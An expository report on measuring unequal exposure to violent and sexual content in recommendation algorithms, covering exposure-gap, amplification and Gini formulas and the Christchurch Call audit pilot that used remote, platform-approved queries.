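# Auditing recommendation algorithms for unequal exposure to violent and sexual content under restricted data access

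## Recommenders, sensitive content and forms of access

Video platforms and social networks hold far more material than any viewer could look through, so they use recommenders, software that selects and orders the items shown to each viewer. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, count at least six places where YouTube uses recommenders, including the homepage, the search page and the video that starts automatically when the last one ends. An impression is one showing of one item to one viewer.

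Sensitive content is violent or sexual material, including legal material that the platform's rules allow. A viewer's exposure rate is the share of their impressions that are sensitive content. Someone who gets 400 impressions in a week, 12 of them sensitive, has an exposure rate of 3 percent. If teenagers on a platform have an exposure rate of 3 percent and adults have a rate of 1 percent, the group exposure gap is two percentage points, or a ratio of three to one. People who audit recommenders, often from outside the company, try to measure such gaps and find out how much of each gap the software causes.

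Item concentration describes how unevenly a recommender spreads its recommendations over items. It is separate from unequal exposure between groups of viewers, since a platform could give most of its recommendations to a tenth of its videos and still show every group the same mix. Auditors often express concentration as a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all items are recommended equally often and approaches 1 when one item gets all the recommendations. Amplification is exposure under the recommender compared with exposure under a stated baseline, such as a chronological feed.

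### From upload to impression

Suppose a user uploads a phone clip of a street fight to Dailymotion, a French video platform. In its transparency report for 2024, Dailymotion (2025) describes several checks on new material. If the title or description contains a word on a list that the company keeps updating, the clip goes to a human moderator. If the sound or picture matches a digital fingerprint of known prohibited or copyrighted material, software removes the clip at once. Another tool scores the text and transcript for likely harm, which helps moderators decide what to review first. A clip that nobody has uploaded before matches no fingerprint, so whether it stays up depends on its title, description and transcript, and on the moderators' judgment.

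When a user reports a video, Dailymotion's moderators can leave it up, remove it, cut off its advertising income, or restrict it as unsuitable for some audiences. A restricted video also loses its advertising, drops out of search results and becomes less visible. The company keeps restricted videos out of its recommendation systems too, according to its *Recommendation Tools Transparency Statement*, last updated in August 2025. YouTube has a comparable measure, age restriction, which deliberately creates an exposure gap between groups of viewers. According to YouTube's help page *Age-restricted content*, age-restricted videos stay on the site, but viewers who are under 18 or signed out cannot watch them.

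Dailymotion gives videos an internal suggestiveness score, which *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes as a combination of violence and sexual-content signals. A video of a fight can carry this score even if moderators take no action on it. Because the score combines both kinds of signal into one number, a bloody fight and a striptease could end up with the same score.

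Meßmer and Degeling explain that TikTok first shows a new video to a small number of users, because the recommender has no record yet of how people react to it (the cold start problem). If the video does well, it moves into larger pools of heavily promoted videos. If these users scroll past, it may get little further, without any decision by a moderator.

The recommender then works in two steps for each viewer. Candidate generation cuts the catalogue down to a manageable list, which YouTube's engineers, quoted by Meßmer and Degeling, put at a few hundred videos. Several algorithms contribute to the list. For instance, one matches topics and another finds videos that people often watch together. A video that none of them selects cannot reach the viewer, even if it would have ranked highly. Ranking then scores the candidates and orders the list. The social network X still builds its main feed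 this way. The code that X (2026) published in May first retrieves candidates, then ranks them with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models.

Dailymotion says its recommender uses what the viewer has watched, liked, shared and followed, along with each video's text, transcript, popularity and recency. Platforms can also demote material when recommending videos. Meßmer and Degeling note that some platforms label permitted material as "borderline" during moderation, and that this label demotes it in the later stages. Websites that embed Dailymotion's player can also promote videos outside the recommender by choosing which of their own videos play next.

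If the fight clip gets through these steps, a viewer sees it and the platform can log an impression. The impression log may have no record of clips that didn't reach the viewer because the platform restricted or demoted them, or because a test audience showed little interest.

### Why legal material is harder to audit

Auditors can identify some banned material by checking it against a reference list. For example, they can compare content with databases of known child sexual abuse images, such as the one provided by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American child protection organisation. Recommenders should never show this material, so every match is a failure.

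Legal violent and sexual content has no such list and no such target. YouTube's examples of what it may age-restrict include provocative dancing, a video that shows only the goriest part of a film or game, and footage, with context, of a survivor's injuries after a road accident. These are judgments of degree and setting, and two careful people could disagree about any of them. Finding such a video on a platform also does not prove that anything has gone wrong. The auditor needs records of impressions to know how often the recommender showed it and to whom.

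Public statistics are also less detailed for demotions and age restrictions than for removals. In 2024, Dailymotion removed 488,426 items that it had detected itself, and classed 24,443 of them as sexual or pornographic and 5,698 as violent. It also reported 802,984 demotions and 60,248 age restrictions, but not how many involved sexual or violent content. The totals in its table add up exactly if the company counted all the demotions as "other".

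Unequal exposure can harm both viewers and creators. Meßmer and Degeling give the example of a young adult in a personal crisis whose TikTok feed shows one self-harm video after another. They also describe people who post encouraging videos about living with mental illness and whose posts the platform blocks or quietly hides (shadow banning). This harms the creators and the viewers who would have wanted their work. A platform that demotes everything close to breaking its rules may well reduce vulnerable viewers' exposure but also silence survivors, sex educators or people filming a war around them. An audit that measures only what viewers saw would count this as an improvement.

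### What an auditor might see

Auditors with the least access can see only what appears on a screen. Some write programs that copy pages (scraping). Some run a simulated account, which imitates a viewer of a chosen age, place or behaviour. Others rely on data donation, in which real users share a record of what a platform showed them. A simulated account can show what a new viewer registered as 15 years old gets in the first hour, but not how often real 15-year-olds get the same. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) calls such accounts at best a proxy for real activity. Donated data are real, but they come from volunteers. DataSkop, a German project that collected YouTube recommendations around the 2021 federal election, recruited through public channels and got a skewed sample.

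Many platforms have offered a public data interface, usually called an API, that lets an auditor's program request data. An API might return the number of public videos with a certain tag, but probably not which viewers the recommender showed them to. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* that the platform decides what an API contains, that it may hold nothing on what users experienced, and that companies have recently cut researchers' access.

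Aggregate results are totals that the platform calculates and publishes, such as Dailymotion's moderation figures. According to the European Commission, platforms in the European Union now report these figures in a single machine-readable template, which makes companies easier to compare. An auditor can use moderation totals to check whether a platform removed more violent videos this year than last, but not whether its recommender showed women more violence than men, because that requires data on impressions.

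Auditors can learn more from queries on real logs. The auditor writes code, the platform runs it on its own records, and the auditor receives only the result. The auditor develops the code using mock data, which are artificial or sample records with the same structure as the real data. In an audit of Dailymotion described by Wagh and colleagues, four outside researchers used this method on 10 million recommendation records to examine whether some of the platform's algorithms promoted suggestive videos more than others did. Such queries can answer that question, but they can only use the fields the platform has loaded. If the records don't include ages, for example, no query can detect a gap in exposure between teenagers and adults.

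An auditor who has the logs can explore them without knowing beforehand what to look for. She might notice that a few thousand viewers receive most of the violent impressions, then check what those people watched the week before. The logs do not show what they would have seen under a different recommender, and reading the recommender's source code does not reveal this either. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that code is useful for learning what a system is designed to maximise, but that the system's effects are hard to see in it.

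To find out how changing a recommender would affect exposure, an auditor needs to be able to run experiments, assigning viewers at random to different versions and comparing what they are shown. Companies do this routinely. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, a project account on the OECD's AI policy site, concludes that companies' internal methods are the best available for studying how recommenders affect users' behaviour on a platform. An experiment could show whether giving less weight to watch time would lower teenagers' exposure rate, but platform records alone could not show whether the lower rate left them any better off. Meßmer and Degeling express the same reservation about measuring the spread of content in general, since what circulates on a platform need not be the cause of what happens to people away from it.

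### Three devices for controlling queries

Platforms that let outsiders query their logs have several ways of limiting what comes out, and it is easy to run them together.

Under policy-based access control, the data owner writes rules on who may run which computations and what results may leave. Wagh and colleagues give a sample policy for health data that requires the requester to have an email address at a trusted domain, the output to contain no personal identifiers, and at least 100 people to take part. The policy allows aggregate functions. Software can apply rules like these without human review.

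Per-query approval requires the owner's staff to review each query before it runs or before they release its result. Dailymotion included this requirement in its access policy, but many policies do not.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's records. A randomised calculation M satisfies the limit at level ε if, for every set S of possible results,

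Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε at 0.1, a given person's presence in the data makes any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. Data owners usually meet the condition by adding random noise to the answer. Each further answer reveals a little more, so the owner sets a privacy budget, which is the total privacy loss allowed across all of an auditor's queries. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so a budget of 1 allows ten queries at 0.1.

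The same team of auditors worked under different access controls at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. At LinkedIn, the system automatically enforced a differential privacy budget on each request, while at Dailymotion, the data governance team reviewed every query by hand. Data owners can also combine these controls. Wagh and colleagues report that the auditors computed Dailymotion's Gini coefficient with differential privacy, in addition to the manual review. *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, from OpenMined, the nonprofit that built the query system, also lists remote querying and differential privacy as separate technologies.

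Noise and human review also guard against different things. Noise protects viewers in the same way whatever the question is about, even if the answer would embarrass the company. A human reviewer may miss a query that exposes somebody's viewing history, and may also reject a query that is harmless to viewers because of what the answer could show. In the deployments that Beers and Toner (2025) discuss in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, the owner could approve or refuse every research question.

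There are three views on how auditors should get their evidence. One is that they should send queries for the platform to approve, which opens real records to outsiders without handing over anybody's data. Another is that they should test platforms without permission, using simulated accounts, scraping and donated data, because a company that grants access can also influence what auditors find. The third is that the law should require platforms to give access, because companies have less reason to volunteer it the more they have to hide.

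## How unequal exposure is measured

Auditors use the word "unequal" for both item concentration and group exposure gaps, but they need different formulas to measure each.

Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, makes a similar distinction between fairness to items and fairness to users. Fairness to items usually concerns how much exposure they get, since exposure benefits whoever made or sells them. Fairness to users usually concerns how good their recommendations are. Exposure to sensitive content doesn't quite fit either description because more of it may leave viewers worse off, so auditors who borrow measures from this literature need to check that a lower score is still an improvement.

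### Exposure rates and group gaps

Suppose a group of viewers g gets n(g) impressions in a month, and s(g) of them are sensitive content. Then:

exposure rate: E(g) = s(g) / n(g)

group difference: E(A) − E(B)

group ratio: E(A) / E(B)

The formulas count impressions rather than videos because people see some videos far more often than others. Facebook (2019) gave this reason for tracking the "prevalence" of rule-breaking content, explaining that a few posts can go viral quickly while others stay online for a long time without anyone seeing them.

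Impressions of sensitive content can be so rare that a simple random sample contains hardly any. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes how companies deal with this by using a model's scores to sample likely cases more often, then correcting for the oversampling. For example, reviewers might check one in 10 of the impressions that the model rates as risky and one in 1,000 of the rest. In the estimate of the exposure rate, each checked impression then counts as 10 if the model rated it as risky and as 1,000 if it didn't.

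An internal Meta study, which Reuters reported in October 2025, compared what different groups of teenagers saw on Instagram. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers and sampled by hand what they had seen over three months, according to the Deccan Chronicle's reprint of the story, *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. Among the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, 10.5 percent of what they saw was close to eating-disorder content, compared with 3.3 percent for the others. A broader set of posts, including mature themes, cruelty and suffering, made up 27 percent of what the first group saw and 13.6 percent for the others. The researchers could not tell whether the posts made these teenagers feel worse or whether the teenagers had looked for them.

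The gap for eating-disorder posts is larger as a ratio (3.2 against 2.0), but the gap for the broader set is larger as a difference (13.4 percentage points against 7.2). An auditor can therefore make either gap look more serious by reporting only one measure. Ratios also become unstable when the lower rate is close to zero, and are undefined when it is zero.

Both figures depend on which content the auditor counts as violent or sexual. Facebook's research found that Black, elderly and low-income users were among those most harmed by disturbing posts, according to a TIME story in the AI Incident Database. The company's researchers were still deciding what counted as disturbing when they wrote their 2019 report.

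The formula for the exposure rate pools all of a group's impressions, so people who watch more count for more. If a group has two viewers, one with 90 sensitive impressions out of 900 and one with none out of 100, the pooled rate is 9 percent, but the average of their individual rates is 5 percent. Neither figure measures how much sensitive content a person sees in total. A teenager who watches for four hours a day at a rate of 3 percent sees far more of it than an adult who watches for ten minutes a day at 10 percent.

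Auditors also need to know what a platform logs as an impression. *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, 2022) reports that Twitter logged one when at least half of a tweet was visible for at least half a second. Auditors who know only the order of a feed have to estimate what people saw. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) uses a model in which a user sees the item at rank r with probability γ^(r − 1). With γ at 0.8, everyone sees the top item and about 41 percent see the fifth. Under this model, two groups with the same number of violent videos in their feeds could have different exposure rates if the videos rank higher for one group.

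### Amplification against a baseline

For a group of viewers g, the formula for amplification is:

amplification: A(g) = E(g) under the recommender / E(g) under the baseline

A recommender can amplify sensitive content equally for two groups with very different exposure. Suppose teenagers have an exposure rate of 3 percent with the recommender and 1.5 percent with a chronological feed, while adults have rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent. Amplification is 2 for both groups, but the teenagers' rate is three times the adults' rate in either feed.

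Sometimes there is no obvious baseline. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 simulated accounts on X for six weeks around the 2024 US election to study posts from people whom the accounts did not follow. A chronological feed has no such posts. As a baseline, they used accounts that followed a politically balanced set of news outlets and both presidential candidates. For each author, they counted appearances per 1,000 posts, giving more weight to posts near the top, and calculated:

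amplification = (exposure in left-leaning accounts + 1) / (exposure in balanced accounts + 1) − 1

They did the same for right-leaning accounts. The most amplified political voices got over 50 percent more exposure than the baseline in the feeds of accounts with the same political leaning.

Adding 1 to both numbers lets the formula work when an author never appears in the balanced accounts, but it also shrinks the result for rare authors. An author who goes from 10 to 30 appearances per 1,000 posts has an amplification of 182 percent, while one who goes from 0.1 to 0.3 has 18 percent, although exposure tripled in both cases. An auditor who used this formula for sensitive content could miss a large relative increase in material that is rare in the feed. With any formula, a high figure is evidence about the recommender only if the baseline does not differ from the recommender in some other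 way that matters.

### Concentration over items

To measure item concentration, auditors have borrowed from economists' work on income. If n videos get x₁, x₂, … xₙ recommendations, and x̄ is the average, the Gini coefficient is:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² x̄)

The numerator is the sum of the gaps between all pairs of videos, with each pair counted twice. If four videos have 70, 10, 10 and 10 recommendations, the first has 60 more than each of the other three, which are tied. The gaps add up to 180, or 360 when each pair counts twice. The denominator is 2 × 16 × 25, or 800, so the Gini coefficient is 360 / 800, or 0.45.

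The Lorenz curve graphs the same distribution. With the videos ordered from least to most recommended, it plots the cumulative share of recommendations against the share of videos. Here the first quarter of the videos has 10 percent of the recommendations, the first half has 20 percent, the first three quarters have 30 percent, and all of them have 100 percent. If every video got the same number of recommendations, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between that diagonal and the actual curve.

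The top-10% share is simpler:

top-10% share = recommendations of the most recommended tenth of videos / all recommendations

Four videos are too few to have a top tenth, but the top quarter, a single video, has 70 percent.

A top share is worth reporting as well, since quite different distributions can have the same Gini coefficient. If two videos got 47.5 percent of recommendations each and the other two got 2.5 percent each, the Gini coefficient would again be 0.45, but the top quarter would have only 47.5 percent. The coefficient's upper limit also depends on the number of items, n. *Harnessing the Fifth Element of Distributional Statistics for Psychological Science* gives this limit as 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 for four videos. Dividing 0.45 by this limit gives a corrected figure of 0.60. The correction is tiny for a catalogue of millions, but not when an auditor compares small categories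 of video.

Lazovich and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, tested these and several other measures on more than 100 million authors who tweeted in August 2021. For every type of interaction, from impressions to retweets with comments, the Gini coefficient was above 0.95 and the top 1 percent of authors received more than 70 percent of the total. The researchers rated the top share highest overall. It varied more from one distribution to another than the Gini coefficient did, and people without training in statistics can understand it.

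Some authors post much more than others, so a high Gini coefficient does not show that the recommender caused the concentration. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) reports a coefficient of 0.72 for the tweets published by the accounts that participants followed, and 0.83 for the tweets that Twitter showed to the participants.

### Why concentration cannot reveal a group gap

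None of these calculations uses information about who watched. For example, only the video with 70 recommendations might be sensitive among the four above, with two groups of viewers receiving 50 impressions each. If each group receives 35 of the 70 sensitive impressions, both have an exposure rate of 70 percent. If one receives 50 and the other 20, the rates are 100 percent and 40 percent, a difference of 60 percentage points and a ratio of 2.5. The videos still have 70, 10, 10 and 10 recommendations, so the Gini coefficient is 0.45 in both cases.

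The gap can also stay the same while the Gini coefficient changes. If seven sensitive videos with 10 recommendations each replace the popular one, all ten videos have 10 recommendations and the Gini coefficient is 0, which is usually read as perfect equality. But if one group still gets 50 of the 70 sensitive impressions, the gap between the groups is still 60 points.

An auditor could instead calculate a Gini coefficient over viewers, using the number of sensitive impressions each person got. This would show whether a few people got most of the impressions, but not which groups those people belonged to. It would also be an odd measure of harm, because it would be 0 if every viewer, including the youngest, got the same number of violent videos, and would stay at 0 if the platform then doubled that number. Economists want a measure of income inequality to be unaffected by such changes of scale,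 and Lazovich and colleagues list this as a desirable property. They also warn that these measures suit quantities for which a more even spread is an improvement, and may be less useful where it is unclear whether more is good or bad.

### Average and heavily exposed viewers

Comparing two groups' exposure rates can miss the heavily exposed viewers who matter most in an audit. For example, two groups might each have 100 viewers, all with the same number of impressions. In one group, every viewer has an exposure rate of 3 percent. In the other, 95 viewers see no sensitive content and five have a rate of 60 percent. Both groups have an overall rate of 3 percent, so the group exposure gap is zero.

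To find the five heavily exposed viewers, an auditor has to look at the upper end of each group's distribution. One way is to report the percentage of viewers whose exposure rate is above a threshold. With a threshold of 50 percent, that is 0 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second. Another way is to report the exposure rate at a high percentile, such as the 99th, alongside the median. The top-10% share can also be used for viewers, where it is the share of a group's sensitive impressions that goes to the most exposed tenth of its viewers.

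In research on misinformation, the median user's exposure was a poor guide to that of the most exposed users. The University of Technology Sydney article *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes data on Facebook around the 2020 US election. Sources that had repeatedly posted falsehoods supplied 1.1 percent of what the median user saw, but 23 percent of users received nearly 80 percent of the content from these sources. For the most exposed 2.5 percent, such sources supplied about 60 percent of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. This figure can't be compared directly with the 1.1 percent because it covers a narrower set of posts. Exposure to violent and sexual content may or may not be this concentrated.

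Heavily exposed people can also respond differently when a platform changes its feed. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a platform experiment in which exposure to toxic content fell by the largest percentage among users who had previously seen the most of it. An average over all users would understate how much their exposure fell.

Some auditors measure whether a viewer saw any harmful content, which is easy to explain but soon stops distinguishing between groups. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok, used simulated accounts that either engaged with mental health videos or avoided them. Potentially harmful videos made up 22.5 percent of what the engaged accounts saw, roughly twice the share for the others. But for every type of account, between 98.5 and 100 percent of sessions included at least one such video in the first 40. That is about what chance would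 produce if each video independently had an 11 percent probability of being harmful, since 99 percent of sessions would then include at least one in the first 40. Doubling the probability could hardly raise that figure.

Measuring the time until the first harmful video preserves more information. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) reports this time in minutes and seconds for accounts registered as 13 and 18 years old on several platforms. The figure may be useful to parents, but it does not show what a viewer sees after that first harmful video.

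### Can concentration stand in for group gaps?

Many companies do not know their users' race or other personal characteristics, and some avoid collecting such data for legal or privacy reasons. The Gini coefficient doesn't need this information. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) tested on Twitter whether auditors could use the coefficient as a rough sign of gaps between groups.

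They used two measures of group gaps. The mean absolute deviation (MAD) is the average distance between each group's average and the mean of all the group averages. The inverse min/max (IMM) compares only the highest and lowest groups, as a measure of the worst case. If K groups have averages a₁ to a_K, and m is the mean of these averages:

MAD = (|a₁ − m| + … + |a_K − m|) / K

IMM = 1 − (lowest group average / highest group average)

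MAD and IMM are both 0 if the groups have the same average. For two groups with exposure rates of 100 and 40 percent, MAD is 30 percentage points and IMM is 0.6.

Ghosh and colleagues first show that the Gini coefficient and MAD can change independently. In their example, six people in two groups of three hold different amounts of a resource, with a Gini coefficient of 0.25 and a MAD of 13.33. Amounts of 10, 20 and 30 in one group and 40, 50 and 50 in the other produce these figures. If the first and last person swap amounts, the Gini coefficient stays at 0.25 because the six amounts are the same, but MAD falls to 0 because both groups now have the same average. If people instead share some of the resource within their own group, the Gini coefficient can fall to 0.21 while MAD doesn't change. Any link between the two measures must therefore come from how a particular platform works.

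To look for such a link, they took Twitter accounts that earlier researchers had matched to US voter records, which gave each author's age, gender, race and political affiliation. They kept 174,600 authors who had tweeted in every month of 2021 and added up the likes and retweets on their 269 million tweets. For each day, they calculated the Gini coefficient, the top 1 percent's share, and MAD and IMM for each way of grouping the authors. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether days with more overall inequality also had larger group gaps. This correlation is 1 if two measures always rise and fall together and 0 if there is no such pattern.

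The days matched in most cases. Correlations with MAD reached 0.61 for authors grouped by a single attribute and 0.78 for authors grouped by a pair, such as race and gender. Correlations with IMM were weaker, and one of the weakest pairs of measures had a correlation of only 0.02. Political affiliation on its own had no statistically significant link with overall inequality.

The weak results for IMM matter for audits of harmful content, where people often care most about the worst-off group. The stronger results may also have a problem. MAD is a number of likes and retweets, so it rises on busy days even if each group's share stays the same. A single viral tweet could raise both MAD and the Gini coefficient that day. IMM is a ratio and does not rise just because totals do, which may partly explain its lower correlations.

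Even a strong correlation might not carry over to viewers' exposure. Ghosh and colleagues studied what authors receive, and note that likes and retweets depend on users' behaviour and on what the platform shows. Authors also generally want engagement, so spreading it more evenly is plausibly an improvement. An author's reach depends heavily on followers, while a viewer's exposure to violence depends on things like viewing history and whether age restrictions apply. Suppose a platform starts to promote small channels, some of which post street fights, and the recommender sends the fights mainly to teenage boys. Concentration among authors would fall, but the gap in exposure to violence between boys and girls would grow.

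Other work has found similar links, but again for the people being recommended. *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms* (Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) found that more unequal rankings went together with larger disparities between groups in simulated social networks. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) shows one way such disparities arise. In its experiment, three large language models repeatedly chose 10 posts out of 100, drawn from a pool of posts by 1,000 authors with known characteristics. Even when given only the text, the models picked authors aged 65 and over more often than their share of the pool would suggest. The models favoured posts on news and social issues, which made up 48.7 percent of these authors' posts and 15.3 percent of posts by authors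 aged 18 to 24. The models also tended to favour negative posts, but the experiment did not vary the viewers, so it could not show whether some groups of viewers would see more negative posts than others.

*Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) used language models to recommend films, jobs and music, and measured how good the recommendations were for each user. For one model on the film data, the Gini coefficient was 0.13 between groups but 0.71 between individuals, so groups with similar averages contained people with very different results. No measure of inequality between individuals reliably ranked the systems in the same order as a measure of inequality between groups, but the system with the lowest Gini coefficient between individuals always had the lowest between groups too. If this also held for sensitive content, a Gini coefficient over viewers could help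 a company choose between versions of a recommender without knowing anyone's race or gender, though it would not show how large the gap between groups was.

### Comparing groups of viewers with groups of videos

Joint multisided exposure fairness, the framework of Wu and colleagues, puts viewers and items into groups at the same time. It has six measures, which cover individual users, groups of users or all users together, each paired with individual items or groups of items. The one closest to a group exposure gap compares groups of users with groups of items:

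GG-F = average of (p(D,U) − p*(D,U))² over all pairs of an item group D and a user group U

p(D,U) is the average probability that a user in group U sees a given item in group D, and p*(D,U) is the target for that probability. A score of 0 means that the two are equal for every pair of groups.

Wu and colleagues use the example of a job site with four candidates and four equally suitable jobs to explain why group measures are necessary. Ideally, each candidate would see each job a quarter of the time. They describe six recommenders that miss this target by a similar amount when exposure is measured for individuals. One shows men only the high-paying jobs and women only the low-paying ones, which the individual measure cannot distinguish from less systematic errors. They also ran 15 recommendation models on a set of film ratings, testing each model at seven levels of added randomness. The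 individual measure typically correlated weakly with the other five measures.

In the four-video example, the item groups are the one sensitive video and the three ordinary ones. If the target for both groups of viewers is 70 percent of impressions for the sensitive video and 10 percent for each of the others, GG-F is 0 for the 35/35 split and 0.05 for the 50/20 split, so it detects the gap that the Gini coefficient misses. If the auditor instead sets the target at 10 percent for the sensitive video and 30 percent for each of the others, GG-F is 0.20 for the 35/35 split and 0.25 for the 50/20 split. Most of the score now comes from showing everybody too much sensitive content, and a score of 0.20 can occur with no gap between the groups of viewers.

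The deviations are also squared, so showing a group less violence than the target is penalized as much as showing it more by the same amount. Equal exposure is a natural target for equally suitable jobs, but for legal violent and sexual content the auditor would have to defend a target for each group, and reasonable people would disagree about what a 15-year-old should see. The difference between two groups' exposure rates requires no target, but it is zero whenever the rates are equal, even if both groups see far too much.

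## The case for platform-approved queries

To measure a gap in exposure between groups of viewers, an auditor needs to know what each group saw, and only the platform has a full record of that. Supporters of platform-approved queries argue that a platform will let outsiders query this record if it keeps the raw data on its own servers and controls what outsiders compute.

Supporters of platform-approved queries accept that companies can have good reasons to refuse access. A viewing history can reveal someone's sexuality or state of mind, and competitors would like to know how a platform ranks its videos. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* gives the example of a spam filter, which spammers could learn to evade if its owner made it public. OpenMined's solution is to let auditors "answer questions using data you can't see". An auditor can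 find out whether teenagers see more violence than adults from the exposure rate for each group, without seeing anyone's viewing history.

If companies can answer such questions safely, they also lose a reason to refuse. Beers and Toner conclude that owners of AI systems can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive grounds for turning researchers away. A company that still refused would have to justify its refusal on other grounds.

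The *OpenMined* entry in the British government's collection of AI assurance techniques compares remote queries with three older kinds of audit. Auditors who take a copy of a system may need a lot of computing power, and the copy can come to differ from the version in use. Auditors who work at the company's offices depend on its rules and resources. Auditors who use an interface built by the company can only ask questions it planned for, and the company can reject any others as too expensive. The entry also criticises data clean rooms because companies delete all data and code after a fixed period, which makes studies hard to repeat. It argues that remote queries free researchers from legal liability, since they never see the underlying records.

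### From the Christchurch attack to the pilot

In March 2019, a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook. A New Zealand government report found that online content had helped to radicalise him. Two months after the attack, Jacinda Ardern and Emmanuel Macron, the leaders of New Zealand and France, launched the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. The companies promised to review whether their algorithms drive users towards such content.

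In 2021, experts at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body that brings together governments and researchers, proposed that social media companies use their own methods to answer questions of public interest. Their follow-up report, *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (2022), finds problems with all the methods available to outsiders for studying recommenders. For example, YouTube's API gave researchers the recommendations for an anonymous user with no viewing history, although recommenders are meant to treat viewers differently.

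The GPAI experts took a study by Twitter as their model. When Twitter introduced a personalised feed in 2016, it kept some users on a chronological one as a control group. Its researchers later compared over 11 million users in this group with over 46 million who had the personalised feed. Users with the personalised feed were often more than twice as likely to see political posts. Twitter published these results without disclosing any user's data or how its recommender worked.

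GPAI proposed a similar study of extremist content, in three phases. Company staff and outside researchers, under a non-disclosure agreement, would first agree on the question and the method. They would register this plan in advance, so that the company could not report only favorable results. Outsiders embedded in the company would check that the study followed the plan. Both sides would then publish a joint paper. Exposure to terrorist content is hard to study because platforms remove it when they find it. GPAI therefore suggested searching old logs for posts that moderators identified later, or measuring exposure to related material such as hate speech. The same approach would suit legal violent content, which stays online.

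In 2022, members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies founded, discussed this plan and two others. Their privacy concerns about the GPAI study were mainly over what embedded researchers would see, not what the public would read. Remote queries address that concern. One of the other plans would have counted recommendations by user group, type of content and moderation action, which is close to what an auditor needs to measure the gap in exposure between groups. That plan met the most resistance. Some members feared that such detailed totals could identify people, and companies would have had to store their data in a new format.

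Twitter informally offered to run GPAI's study using OpenMined's software. Those talks did not continue, but in September 2022 Ardern announced a larger project, the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. The partners were New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft, and OpenMined would build the tools. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined. Rawhiti-Connell, in *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement*, put the whole project at $1.5 million and noted that Meta, Google and TikTok had not joined. In a statement reported by Craymer for Reuters, the partners acknowledged that the initiative "won't tell us all we need to know" about the outcomes of algorithms.

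The GPAI experts welcomed the initiative but warned against waiting for the software, because Twitter had done its own study without it and legislators needed evidence soon. The experts also thought that auditors would still have to talk to a company's engineers, who know which measurements make sense on their platform.

The pilot ended on November 11, 2023, almost 14 months after the announcement. OpenMined had installed its software at Dailymotion and Microsoft's LinkedIn. Beers and Toner also mention a collaboration with Twitter, but the *OpenMined* entry does not list Twitter among the pilot's deployments. Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter had been announced just as GPAI's report went to press. The pilot was less ambitious than GPAI's proposal because the four outside researchers queried existing logs and did not design an experiment.

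### How a query runs

OpenMined's software, PySyft, is a free, open-source library for the programming language Python. An audit with it has six steps:

1. **Upload.** The company sets up a PySyft server on its own cloud system and loads the records onto it. Dailymotion's records linked each video's ID, title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it.
2. **Mock data.** The company gives the auditor mock data, on which to write and test code with ordinary data-analysis tools.
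3. **Proposal.** The auditor sends the company a question, the code and an explanation of how the code answers the question.
4. **Review.** The server alerts the company, whose staff can read the code when they have time. Software can also check the request against rules.
5. **Execution.** If the request passes, the server runs the code on the real records.
6. **Release.** The auditor receives the result, with added noise if the company requires it. The records stay on the server.

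Auditors who cannot browse the records may not know what to ask. In the pilot, one researcher first produced descriptive statistics on both companies' data, and the others built their projects on those statistics.

Steps 3 and 4 give the company a chance to protect its users, but its staff also learn what the auditor suspects before anyone outside the company has an answer. This may be harmless or even useful, since an engineer who reads the code might spot a mistake, such as a misunderstood field. But companies do not get this advantage when someone audits them with simulated accounts.

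### Automatic rules and manual review

In step 4, the company can rely on automatic rules, its staff, or both. Wagh and colleagues illustrate the options with two short pieces of code. One is the health data policy, with its minimum of 100 participants. The other, for research data, requires manual approval of every query. It also requires a cryptographic method for combining data from several sources that remains secure even if most of the computers involved collude.

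The rules in both examples are short English phrases, such as a ban on "PII in output" (personally identifiable information), and both policies name a language model to handle requests. Wagh and colleagues explain that such a model can interpret requests nobody anticipated. This makes the rules more flexible, but also less predictable than they look. Software can reliably count to 100, but a language model has to judge whether a table of rare viewing habits identifies anyone.

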